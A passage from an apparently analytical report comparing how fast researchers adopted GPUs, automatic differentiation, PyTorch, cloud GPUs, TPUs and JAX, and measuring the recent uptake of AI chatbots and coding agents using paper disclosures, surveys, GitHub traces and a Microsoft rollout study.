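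Moving data also costs money, because cloud companies usually charge customers to download it. At 9 cents a gigabyte, a group that brings 10 terabytes of results back to campus pays $900. In the survey by Chalker and colleagues, 36 of the 53 institutions reported that data transfer and networking made up no more than 10% of their spending on research computing. But they used the cloud so little that this doesn't show what heavy users pay.

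In EDUCAUSE's interviews, many of the researchers who worked with machine learning said they had moved away from the cloud, mainly because of the cost. Local machines also spared them the risk of an unexpectedly large bill. A few technology managers were moving to the cloud, because they no longer wanted to replace hardware every few years and liked paying only for the computing they needed. These are impressions from interviews rather than counts, and the selection may favour local machines, since several of the case studies feature HP workstations.

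Some universities have moved entirely to the cloud, at least for teaching. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) quotes experts whose institutions had "gone completely to Google Cloud" or AWS, partly because students will need those skills at work. The experts named cost and unpredictability as the main drawbacks.

### Industrial laboratories

CSET's figures imply that 78% of industry researchers used something other than on-premises compute for at least some of their work. OpenAI and Anthropic have trained their models largely in data centres owned by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have also invested in one or both companies. Google's researchers use Google's own data centres, so the distinction between cloud and on-premises compute means little for them. A company can usually rent or buy with the same funds, so it can choose to rent when starting sooner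 is worth the extra cost. However, in a 2026 survey of 1,500 people who manage computing for large organisations, two thirds had moved some AI work from public clouds back to private ones or their own machines, according to Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026). Cloudera, which sells software for such private systems, commissioned the survey, and the respondents weren't researchers.

### Public computers

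Governments also offer researchers free computing. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, which lets researchers apply for free time on shared machines. CSET estimated that the first six systems had a combined capacity of about 5,000 H100s, the fastest widely used GPU at the time. That is roughly one for every five people on CSET's list of US authors. Switzerland, a much smaller country, was planning 10,000 H100s for its universities, according to Khandelwal and colleagues.

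More of CSET's respondents chose grants as useful (325) than government computing (268). One argued that governments are bad at predicting what researchers will need and should let researchers decide. A few doubted that public machines would stay up to date. Busy public machines also have queues, and EDUCAUSE's interviewees described leaving the NSF's older shared computers because they couldn't book enough consecutive time.

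The US programme is growing. In September 2026 the NSF set up a permanent operations centre for the resource, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run together (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). A month earlier it had started a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs, beginning with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). If the ten shared the money equally and spent it all on hardware, each could buy 320 GPUs at the 2024 price of about $250,000 for a server with eight H100s. Demand may still outrun supply, because the number of users and the cost of hardware are rising faster than public investment, according to the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*.

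### Slow growth or a low ceiling?

Nobody seems to have asked academics the same question about cloud use often enough to plot adoption over time. *Results from a second longitudinal survey of academic research computing* (Geva, Chalker and colleagues, 2021), by much the same group as Chalker's earlier survey, found that campus computing in 2021 was still largely on-premises and slow to adopt commercial clouds. In November 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026) still cited the 85% figure from April 2024 as evidence of what academics have.

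Recent data on project size suggest that most academics can manage without the cloud. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined papers about large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 of their first authors. The median project used four GPUs, and most used one to eight, which fit in a single server. Researchers who want to train larger models would gain most from renting, but they would also get the largest bills.

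Academic researchers may face more pressure to rent cloud computing if campus clusters fall behind. According to *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), computing capacity was growing by about 18% a year at US universities, compared with 78% in industry. At those rates, university capacity doubles about every four years and industry capacity about every 14 months.

Among academics, the S-curve for paid cloud computing seems to have a low ceiling. More than 13 years after Amazon first rented out GPUs, only about one in seven of the Brown respondents had any money for cloud computing. Griliches's marginal corn farmers never switched because they had little to gain, but many academics would gain from renting, since they wait for days or give up experiments that their cluster can't run. The problem is that they have to pay for it from their tightest budget. The ceiling could therefore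 rise without any change in the technology, and AI research assistants that charge by use could face a similar one. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025), a workshop report, calls public clouds "prohibitively expensive" for leading-edge research but well suited to short bursts of heavy computing, and recommends that funders include computing time in their grants.

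## What separated the fast shifts from the slow ones?

PyTorch overtook TensorFlow at research conferences in about two years, although it trained networks at much the same speed. GPUs trained large networks up to 70 times faster than CPUs, but most ImageNet entries didn't use them until more than six years after CUDA was released. The size of the gain therefore can't explain the difference. The effort of switching, and whether researchers already had the data, methods and software they needed, explain it better. Neither explains why academics rent so few cloud computers. The main obstacle there is who pays.

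### The four shifts side by side

| | GPUs | Automatic differentiation | PyTorch | Cloud GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | February 2007 (CUDA) | 2010 (Theano) | January 2017 | November 2010 |
| First research use | By 2005 as graphics programs, 2009 with CUDA | 2008, in Montreal | 2017 | No reliable date |
| Convincing demonstration | Autumn 2012 | None | None | None |
| Majority use | 2013 at ImageNet, 2013 to 2018 among neural network researchers | About 2016 | September 2018 to March 2019 at conferences | Not among academics paying for it by 2024 |
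| Years from release to majority | 6½ at ImageNet, up to 11 elsewhere | About 6 | About 2 | More than 13 so far |
| Ceiling | Nearly everyone who trains neural networks | Nearly everyone who trains neural networks | About 80% of papers that name a framework | About 15% of academics have a cloud budget |

PyTorch's ceiling comes from a Papers with Code count of NeurIPS 2023 papers, cited in *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025). The share in 2020 was already 75%, so the curve had probably almost levelled off. The share of researchers who use PyTorch at all can be higher than its share of papers. *Introducing Milabench* (Delaunay, Bouthillier and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96% of researchers at Mila, the Montreal institute where Theano was developed, used PyTorch. Only 5% used TensorFlow, and all of them also used PyTorch.

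### Testing the explanations

In the table below, an explanation fits a case if it correctly predicts how quickly researchers shifted. For example, the size of the gain doesn't fit GPUs, because they offered a large gain but researchers adopted them slowly.

| Explanation | GPUs | Automatic differentiation | PyTorch | Cloud GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gain | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
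| Cost of learning and rewriting code | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Data, methods and libraries ready | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public benchmark | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copying and shared code | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| New students | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who pays | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Griliches found that farmers took up hybrid corn faster where it was more profitable. That idea explains the adoption of research tools better if the gain is measured for each researcher instead of for the tool. GPU adoption then fits better, since most researchers had no large networks to speed up in 2009. But this version is hard to test, because one can always say afterwards that the people who ignored a tool had little to gain.

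The effort of switching is a better-supported explanation, because companies with existing models to convert moved to PyTorch later than researchers, who could start their next project in it. Theano fits only partly, since it was much easier to use than CUDA but adoption still took about six years. Cloud GPUs don't fit, because adoption was slow even though a program written for a campus GPU usually runs on a rented one with few changes.

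Researchers needed ImageNet and training methods such as dropout before they took up GPUs, and networks complicated enough to require reverse-mode differentiation before they took that up. When Facebook released PyTorch, the large datasets and Nvidia's libraries already existed, and researchers were used to working with frameworks. For cloud GPUs, nothing obvious was missing after about 2012. This explanation also has a weakness, because a historian can nearly always find a missing piece in hindsight.

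A public benchmark clearly helped GPUs spread, because ImageNet teams could see AlexNet's lead and most copied its method within a year. A contest couldn't have done this for PyTorch, because a network scores about the same whichever framework it is written in. Researchers could learn that PyTorch was convenient by trying it on a small problem, but a small trial couldn't show them that a very large network would beat every other method, so a public contest mattered more for GPUs.

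Shared code mostly strengthens a tool that is already ahead. It helped later ImageNet teams and Caffe users, but it couldn't protect TensorFlow's lead over PyTorch. It explains little about cloud adoption, since people can copy a program and still run it wherever they choose.

New students can change a field quickly even if nobody already in it switches tools. If every newcomer chooses the new tool, it reaches half of all users once the field has doubled. At the five conferences counted in 2018 and 2019, papers naming one of the two frameworks rose from 445 to 873. With that much growth, a tool could go from no use to 49% in one year without any existing researchers switching. But newcomers don't choose freely. Kaggle's many students probably stayed with TensorFlow because their courses used it, and a new doctoral student tends to get an account on the same campus cluster as everyone else.

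Who pays is the only explanation that fits both PyTorch and the cloud well. PyTorch was free, while researchers often pay for the cloud from their grants. Mila, for example, has more than 1,000 researchers and buys GPUs for its own cluster. But Theano and the gaming cards of 2009 spread slowly, even though Theano was free and the cards were cheap.

Ease of switching, readiness and payment together plausibly explain all four cases. But four cases are too few to distinguish between seven explanations. Readiness and new students have identical rows in the table, so we can't tell from these cases which of them mattered.

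### Frameworks that lost their users

Automatic differentiation caught on, but Theano, the framework that brought it to many researchers, was one of the first to be discontinued. In September 2017 Yoshua Bengio's laboratory announced that it would stop developing Theano after version 1.0. Synced's *RIP Theano* (2017) attributes this to a lack of steady support and maintenance, which Google and Microsoft could provide for their frameworks. Bengio wrote that supporting Theano was "no longer the best way" to help new research ideas.

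Support from a large company was not enough either. *ML Framework Comparison*, an unsigned web guide, says that developers lost interest in Microsoft's framework, CNTK, and in MXNet, a framework backed by Amazon. It says CNTK had faded by 2020 or 2021, though the guide is weak evidence for the date. The Apache Software Foundation made MXNet a top-level project in September 2022 and retired it a year later, according to the foundation's *Apache MXNet* page.

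Chainer is the most useful comparison with PyTorch because it offered eager execution about a year and a half earlier. Its developers were still promoting it in August 2019, when *Chainer* (2019) described its familiar interface, GPU support and freedom to use ordinary Python. Four months later its maker, Preferred Networks (2019), announced that it would move its own research to PyTorch and limit Chainer to maintenance. Convenience helped PyTorch, but Chainer lost despite offering much of the same convenience.

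Google's Swift for TensorFlow required more of its users because it built automatic differentiation into Swift, a language few machine learning researchers knew. The project ended in February 2021, according to its closing note, which describes it as an experiment and lists more than 30 ready-made models among its achievements. Google had not answered questions about the decision when TechCentral.ie published *Swift for TensorFlow project shuts down*. In *Welp! Swift for TensorFlow Archived*, a discussion among users of the rival language Julia, one person guessed that JAX had taken over the momentum. This outsider's guess makes sense because JAX let researchers use automatic differentiation without leaving Python.

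### TPUs and JAX

Google's TPUs and its newer framework, JAX, have both lasted, but their adoption has been uneven. Google entered the market for AI chips in 2017 with the second version of the TPU. Most researchers outside Google were soon using PyTorch, which worked badly on TPUs.

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) compared how well PyTorch worked on a GPU and a TPU. They ran short tests of 63 PyTorch functions, including the most popular ones and a random sample of the rest. On the GPU, 8% of the functions failed at least some of their tests, compared with 44% on the TPU. About 81% of the functions they could time on both chips ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. JAX had almost no failures on either chip, and 92% of its functions ran faster on the TPU. The PyTorch slowdowns probably exaggerate what a researcher would see, because the study timed functions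 separately and TPU software works best when it can prepare a whole program in advance. The failures are harder to dismiss, since a single unsupported function can stop a project.

Google had offered a way to run PyTorch on TPUs since 2020, but according to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), that method lacked eager execution, made users mark up their code and took a long time to prepare programs. TorchTPU, a joint project of Google and Meta (formerly Facebook), aims to let a PyTorch model run on a TPU after changing one word, although reaching full speed takes more work. It appeared in October 2026, nine years after the second TPU. Much of the TPU's slow spread therefore came from a lag in availability, as with corn in the American South. How people could pay for TPUs probably mattered too. Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported the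 first sales of TPUs to outside customers that same month. Before then, universities couldn't buy their own TPUs.

Only a minority of researchers use TPUs. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia will account for about 91% of the AI chips named in open papers this year. Subtracting the shares of the other makers it lists leaves less than 5% for TPUs. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) looked at 4,000 of the most downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that Google was the main user of TPUs, though they found no indication of the hardware used for at least 40% of the models.

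TPUs look much more important when measured by computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) lists 5 gigawatts of TPU capacity under contract to Anthropic, although most figures on its list are upper limits. A few very large customers can make a chip important even if most researchers never use it, just as the share of farmers growing hybrid corn could differ from the share of acres planted with it.

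JAX, which Google released in 2018, also has a few large users. *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX*, by two Google managers (Iyer and Kilaru, 2025), lists Anthropic, xAI and Apple as companies that use it as one of their tools for building large models. At Mila, 26% of researchers used JAX, mostly for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Only 2.6% used it without PyTorch, so most JAX users used both. Delaunay and colleagues say its use at Mila was rising steadily, and it may not have peaked.

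### What the failures do to an average lag

GPUs, automatic differentiation and PyTorch took about 6½, 6 and 2 years to reach majority use, an average of 4.8 years. Cloud GPUs had not reached it among academics after 13.4 years, so including them would raise the average to at least about 7 years.

Adding CNTK, Chainer, MXNet, Swift for TensorFlow, TPUs and JAX makes ten tools, and there is no sign that any of these six ever reached majority use. The ten therefore have no meaningful mean or median lag, because most of them never reached that point. A forecaster can still use 4.8 years as a rough estimate of how long a successful tool takes, but it doesn't indicate whether a tool will succeed. Three in ten is probably too high a success rate for new tools in general, because the list of failures includes only those well known enough to have left a record.

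The result also depends on whether the tool being counted is a method or a particular framework. Automatic differentiation succeeded as a method, while Theano, CNTK, Chainer and MXNet all fell out of use. A forecast in 2010 that the method would succeed would have been right, but a forecast that any one framework would succeed would probably have been wrong.

The record may also omit many slow shifts, because a tool can spread slowly only if someone keeps it going in the meantime. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes several special-purpose chips for neural networks from the 1990s that didn't last, partly because they had no consumer market. Nvidia could keep improving GPUs for years before most AI researchers wanted them, because people bought them to play games. Frameworks need constant maintenance, and a company or laboratory can stop paying for it once a rival pulls ahead.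 The winning frameworks may therefore seem to have spread quickly partly because slower ones rarely lasted long enough to win.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that researchers often judge an idea partly by how well it suits the available hardware and software, and says that an idea that succeeds for this reason has won the "hardware lottery". Neural networks are the main example. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by the end of the 1980s, but most researchers took them seriously only decades later. Ordinary processors were too slow for large networks, and most of the special machines built for AI in that period were designed for logic programs. LISP and Prolog, the languages that AI students were expected to learn, were also good for writing explicit rules but awkward for neural networks.

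The broader claim is harder to establish because, as Hooker acknowledges, it is difficult to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, designed to help image recognition cope with rotated objects, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. This is good evidence that hardware makes some ideas slower to test, but it doesn't show that capsule networks would have beaten convolutional ones at equal speed. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers, the design behind most language models. Chip makers now optimise for transformers, so rival designs may never get a fair test.

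*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware. They can write algorithms for a new kind of chip before it is widely available, which gives its makers a reason to produce it. This argument has some force, since chip makers now design for neural networks. But Hooker notes that a new chip costs tens of millions of dollars and pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to wait for evidence that an idea works, which is hard to get if the idea runs badly on existing chips.

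Hooker's argument matters for measuring adoption because a tool can change who counts as a potential user. Suppose 10 of a field's 100 researchers train neural networks, and six of them use a new chip after three years. That is most of the researchers who benefit from the chip, but only 6% of the field. Its success then leads 50 others to take up neural networks, and after ten years 60 of the 100 use the chip. The time to majority use is three years among the researchers who originally stood to benefit, and ten years across the whole field. The first count leaves out the 40 who still don't use the chip, some of whom may have good ideas that run badly on it.

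GPUs followed a similar pattern. Their adoption ceiling among people who train neural networks is close to 100%, partly because that group now consists of people whose work suits a GPU. Counting only this group fairly measures how fast researchers adopt a tool that helps with their existing work. It leaves out the years in which other researchers change what they work on, and the researchers who never find a use for the tool.

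## How quickly are researchers taking up AI research assistants?

Most machine learning researchers were disclosing AI use in their papers within three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by autumn 2026 nearly all were. Coding agents are newer and less common. About a year after the first widely used ones appeared, 20% of the social scientists in one survey used them regularly. The measured adoption lag depends on which tools count as AI research assistants and how much use counts as adoption.

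### Three tools with three start dates

| Tool | Start date | What it does | How outsiders can count its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 2021 (GitHub Copilot) | Suggests the next lines while a person types | Surveys only |
| Chatbots | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | Answer questions and write or edit text and code | Surveys and statements in papers |
| Coding agents | February 2025 (Claude Code preview) | Carry out whole programming tasks | Surveys, statements and traces in public code |

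A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The user describes a task, and the model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the conversation, and the model chooses its next action. The loop ends when the model judges the task complete. A user can approve each action or let the agent work alone.

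Choosing a start date for agents is a matter of judgement. The open-source agent Aider dates from 2023, and the code editor Cursor added an agent in late 2024. But use was very limited in 2024 and began to climb faster when Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI released Codex in April, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) dates Claude Code's general release to May.

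Brand names also make adoption harder to date, because one name can cover several tools. A researcher who reports using Copilot could mean the original code completion, the chat window added later, the agent mode added in May 2025 or the command-line agent available since February 2026.

### What machine learning researchers disclose

Figures on machine learning researchers' use of AI assistants are scarce, and the best ones come from statements in their papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) drew 160 submissions at random from ICLR 2027, one of the field's main conferences. They classified each paper by the most substantial help it reported in the section on AI use that every submission must now contain.

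| Most substantial use reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, including translation, literature search and figures | 61 | 38% |
| Code | 37 | 23% |
| Advice on the research, such as ideas, analysis or proofs | 37 | 23% |
| Research work that AI did largely on its own | 24 | 15% |
| AI only as part of the paper's method | 1 | 1% |
| No AI | 0 | 0% |

None of the 160 randomly chosen papers included a statement denying AI use, so probably fewer than 2% of all submissions would include one. About 61% of the authors reported using AI for more than help with writing (95% confidence interval 54 to 69%).

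The 15% in the fourth row does not measure coding agent use. An author who used Claude Code to write a program but ran the experiments themselves would probably belong in the second row. Some of the 24 papers may involve a different kind of agent, such as one that summarises the literature. Leysen and colleagues also assigned vague statements to the lowest level they could mean, which lowers the counts for the higher levels.

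Disclosure was less common a year earlier. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI disclosure statements in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 in autumn 2025. A few statements said that no AI had been used, but nearly all mentioned using it to edit or polish text. So more than half of the submissions disclosed some AI use, just under three years after ChatGPT appeared.

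The rise from 64% to almost 100% doesn't measure growth in use, because the disclosure rules changed. ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model in 2026, but it didn't require every paper to include a section on it until 2027. ICLR's example for 2027 also lists the tasks for which the authors did not use AI, so authors are now less likely to leave a task out by accident. Many authors who disclosed nothing in 2025 had probably used AI too.

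Disclosure rules also explain some of the difference between conferences. At EMNLP 2025, a large language-processing conference, 40% of accepted papers included a statement about AI use. The society behind EMNLP asks for disclosure only in certain cases, depending partly on whether the AI produced new text, while ICLR asked for disclosure of all AI use.

Authors who don't disclose their use of AI have run little risk of being caught. ICLR (2026) reported that it enforced its rules mostly by flagging reviews that AI had probably written and by finding references to papers that don't exist. Neither check would catch an author who had an AI debug the code. The conference ICML allowed some of its 2026 reviewers to use AI and had others agree not to. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), it caught 398 reviewers breaking the agreement and rejected 497 papers as a result,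 about 2% of all submissions. These violations happened in reviewing, not research, but they show that some researchers use AI even after agreeing not to.

Authors may also be penalised for disclosing that they used an agent. Leysen and colleagues gave the same 150 papers to six AI reviewers, varying the attached statement about AI use. Three of the six gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. None changed their ratings significantly when it described help with writing, code or research advice. If authors expect lower ratings for disclosing an agent's work, they have a reason to call it "assistance", and the true figure for agents may be higher than 15%.

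Machine learning seems to be ahead of other sciences. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that, of 150 manually checked AI disclosure statements from scientific papers in many fields, 71% mentioned help with the manuscript, 21% other uses in the research process, and 11% declared no use. The comparison is rough because the papers come from many journals with different rules.

### Social scientists

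Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports the best survey that separates chatbot use from agent use. Of the 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed in late February and March 2026, 81% said they had used generative AI to help with research at least once. Only 20% said they used a command-line coding assistant, such as Codex, Cursor or Claude Code, more than once a week and could name the tool.

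The two questions cover different tools and different amounts of use, so the 61-point gap doesn't show how much less popular agents are. A researcher who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 counts towards the 81%, but one who uses an agent every second week doesn't count towards the 20%. The agent question also left out people who used agents only through desktop applications.

Use of agents varied much more between fields than use of AI in general:

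| Group | Regular users of coding agents |
|---|---|
| Economists | 39% |
| Political scientists | 25% |
| Public health researchers | 6% |
| Communication researchers | 6% |
| Education researchers | 4% |

The share was just over a quarter among doctoral students and postdocs, and less than half that among tenured professors. Respondents with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use agents as those with typically female names, even within the same discipline and career stage. Respondents at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents.

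The differences between fields fit Griliches's finding that farmers with more to gain adopted hybrid corn sooner. An economist who spends days cleaning data and running regressions can hand much of that work to an agent. Among the agent users, 97% used AI to write data analysis code, compared with 77% of people who used other AI tools. Only a third of all AI users had ever used it to draft prose.

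Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, recruited the respondents for a study that offered free access to Claude, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues. If agent users were twice as likely as others to take part, the survey's 20% would correspond to a true share of about 11%. The bias may be smaller, because an earlier group that received a more general invitation was fairly similar, and people who already paid for an agent had less reason to sign up for a free one.

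Agent users reported posting about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but they did not report submitting more papers to journals. Anthropic warns that the early adopters may already have been more productive, and it is running a randomised experiment to find out.

### Traces on GitHub

Coding agents leave evidence of their use that completion tools and chatbots don't. Claude Code, for example, adds itself as co-author to each commit (saved change) it makes. Projects also contain instruction files for agents, with names such as CLAUDE.md, and some agents label the branches of code they create.

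Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched for such traces in public projects on GitHub. They chose projects with at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, and at least one commit in the previous three months. They then built their estimates in three steps:

1. They searched every project for agent files, including files that a project's settings mention but keep private.
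2. Among the projects without such files, they took a random sample of about 16,000 and searched the commits and proposed changes for agents. Adding the result to the first step gives the low estimate.
3. They checked how often the commit search worked on projects that did have agent files. In October 2025 it found an agent in only 54% of them. If it misses the same proportion elsewhere, the result of the second step is too low and has to be divided by 0.54, which gives the high estimate.

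| | 31 October 2025 | 21 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 129,134 | 128,018 |
| Projects with agent files | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Agent commits among sampled projects without files | 8.6% | about 11.5% |
| Share of projects with files that also had agent commits | 54% | 61% |
| Low estimate | 15.9% | 22.2% |
| High estimate | 22.6% | 28.7% |

The 11.5% is calculated backwards from the low estimate, and it also reproduces the high estimate, so the method seems to have been the same both times. The projects are probably the same too. Robbes and colleagues drew their list in August 2025, and a loss of 1,116 projects in under four months is about what one would expect as owners delete projects or make them private. The search expanded from 48 to 54 agents, which could explain a little of the increase but not most of it, because the added agents had few users.

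The two dates are 113 days apart. Both estimates rose by a little over six percentage points, or about 1.7 points a month.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 15 to 19% in mid-October 2025, but this should not count as a third point on the curve because it comes from an earlier run of the same study, about two weeks before the October run in the table. Between the two runs, the low estimate hardly changed while the high one rose from 19% to 22.6%, which looks more like a revised calculation than real growth.

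Adoption rose unevenly. It sped up at the end of February 2025, when Claude Code appeared, and again from mid-May, when several companies released agents. Growth slowed between September and December, then picked up sharply at the start of 2026, after new models had improved at agent tasks. A forecaster with data only up to December could easily have concluded that adoption was levelling off.

### What the GitHub counts miss

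Some projects in the count barely use agents. In October 2025, 41% of the projects with visible agent files had no detectable agent commits. Some had probably tried an agent once and left the file behind, in which case the correction in the third step above is too large. In 18% of these projects, however, more than a fifth of the commits involved agents. Among projects with at least one agent commit and ten or more commits since adopting, the median share of commits involving agents was 6.7%. Counting adopters therefore overstates how much of the work has changed, as it did with farmers who planted one field of hybrid corn.

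Robbes and colleagues think the errors in the other direction are probably larger. Users can switch off Claude Code's signature with one setting, and Codex doesn't sign its commits. Some people let an agent write the code and then save the changes themselves. The search also missed agents that weren't on its list and work that never reached a project's main version.

The share of projects that use agents could also be far higher than the share of programmers who do, because one user is enough to make a project count. If 5% of programmers used agents and chose their projects at random, 40% of projects with ten contributors would have at least one user. But this effect seems small, because in October the share of projects with agent files was 7 to 8% at nearly every project size and rose to 11% only in the tenth of projects with the most contributors.

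New projects adopted agents much more often than old ones. In October, 21% of the youngest tenth of projects had agent files, compared with 4.7% of the oldest tenth. As with PyTorch, this should speed up adoption among researchers, who often start new projects.

Projects labelled as machine learning or deep learning had rates close to the average for all topics, around 22%, while those about language models, agents or ChatGPT had rates of 35% or more. Few of these projects are likely to be the code for a single paper, which often has fewer than 100 commits. The study is therefore better evidence about people who build machine learning software than about people who run experiments with it.

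Anthropic has since said that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity is more than twice its late-2025 level. If its baseline matches the estimates above, at least 32% of projects now have agent activity on the low estimate, and more than 45% on the high one. Anthropic has an interest in reporting a high figure, but growth of that size is plausible given the acceleration in early 2026.

### Scientists' public code

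Yang (2026), in *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, used Claude Code's signature to look for individual scientists who use the tool. Some researchers link their GitHub account to their ORCID profile, a public record that identifies them by number. Yang found 15,933 such researchers with active accounts and recent peer-reviewed publications. By February 2026, 331 of them (2.1%) had made commits with Claude Code.

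Adoption was highest among economists and social scientists, at up to 3.4%, and was about 1.4% among mathematicians and environmental scientists. Extrapolating from recent growth, Yang projected that adoption would reach about 10% across all these scientists by the end of 2026.

Yang's figures are much lower than those from Anthropic's survey, which ran at almost the same time. About 86% of the agent users in the survey used Claude Code, so some 17% of the social scientists used it regularly, five times Yang's highest figure of 3.4%. Missing signatures explain part of the gap. If Yang's method missed users at the same rate as the GitHub search missed agent commits in February, 3.4% would become about 5.6%. The remaining threefold gap is probably because enthusiasts answered the survey and because researchers keep their analysis code private, as social scientists with confidential data often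 must. Yang's 2.1% is best read as a minimum. The true share of regular users among quantitative social scientists in early 2026 was probably between 6% and 20%.

The two sources also differ on career stage. In Yang's data, people early in their careers and senior scientists used Claude Code more than those who had first published three to ten years earlier, while Anthropic found that use was lowest among tenured professors. This may be because the professors who appear in public commits are the unusual ones who still write code.

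### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026. It studied the uptake of Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, among engineers who did not already have Claude Code. Because Microsoft knew which engineers had access, the study could identify those who had the chance to use the agent and declined, which surveys and public traces can't do.

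The strongest predictor of trying the tool was whether colleagues used it. When more than a quarter of the people under an engineer's manager's manager had used it in the past two weeks, the engineer's odds of starting that week were 216% higher than when nobody had. For an engineer who otherwise had a 2% chance of starting, that would mean about 6%. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's own manager used it. Similar engineers tend to work together, so imitation can't be assumed to explain the whole effect. But company-wide enthusiasm can't be the cause, because the comparison was between engineers in the same division and the same week.

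The odds of trying the tool were 13 to 14% lower for junior engineers than for mid-level ones, and 22% higher for engineers one level above mid-level. Junior social scientists, by contrast, were more likely than senior ones to adopt AI tools. One explanation is that doctoral students do most of the coding in a research group, while senior engineers at Microsoft still write code and know how to divide a task and check the result.

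Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted an engineer as retained after using the tool on at least 5 of the first 14 days. Engineers who had used Copilot in their code editor had 49 to 83% higher odds of trying the new agent but 12 to 15% lower odds of continuing to use it, perhaps because they had a familiar tool to return to. Those who already produced the most code were the most likely to keep using the agent. How long someone had worked at Microsoft made almost no difference.

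Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured the effect by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code that coworkers have accepted. They took the active engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January and predicted how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without it. They based the prediction on 15 months of earlier data and the output of engineers who never used either agent. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5 to 33.7%). As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation as if the agents had arrived in October 2025 and, as expected, found no effect.

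The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be chance. In a separate comparison of each engineer's own weeks, weeks with three days of agent use had 15% more merged pull requests than weeks with none, and weeks with five or more days had 50% more. Part of this difference may arise because people use an agent more in weeks when they have many small changes to make. Merged pull requests are also a crude measure, because an engineer can split one change into three. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the check with the false start date makes the 24% hard to dismiss entirely.

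An employer can also end adoption. Soon after the study period, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw Claude Code licences from most engineers and move those engineers to Copilot CLI. Heavy use of such agents can cost a large organisation millions of dollars a year. Academics may also struggle with the cost on a smaller scale, as they do with cloud computing.

### The lags

| Tool and start date | Group | What counts as use | Time since start | Share |
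|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, November 2022 | ICLR 2026 submissions | Statement on AI use | Just under 3 years | 64% |
| | Quantitative social scientists | Ever used AI for research | 3¼ years | 81% |
| | ICLR 2027 submissions | Any disclosed use | Just under 4 years | Over 99% |
| Coding agents, February 2025 | GitHub projects | Any trace | 8 months | 16 to 23% |
| | GitHub projects | Any trace | 1 year | 22 to 29% |
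| | Scientists with linked GitHub accounts | Signed commit by Claude Code | 1 year | 2% |
| | Quantitative social scientists | More than once a week | 1 year | 20% |
| | ICLR 2027 submissions | AI did research work largely on its own | Just over 1½ years | 15% |

Measuring the chatbot rows from GitHub Copilot's release in 2021 would add more than a year to each. It would also mix two tools, since the disclosures and the 81% figure include any kind of generative AI.

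Most machine learning researchers were using AI tools within about three years of ChatGPT's release, and probably sooner. The first usable count put the share at 64%, which left out anyone who used the tools without saying so, and no earlier count shows when the share passed 50%. Much of this use was light, and the most common task was polishing text. The three-year figure doesn't measure how long researchers take to hand over experiments to AI.

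Coding agents did not reach majority use among researchers in any count. Most of the measurements date from February or March 2026, when agents were already spreading quickly, so they reflect the first year better than the end of 2026. The ICLR 2027 figure is more recent but covers only papers whose authors said AI had worked largely on its own.

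## How long after adoption does research speed up?

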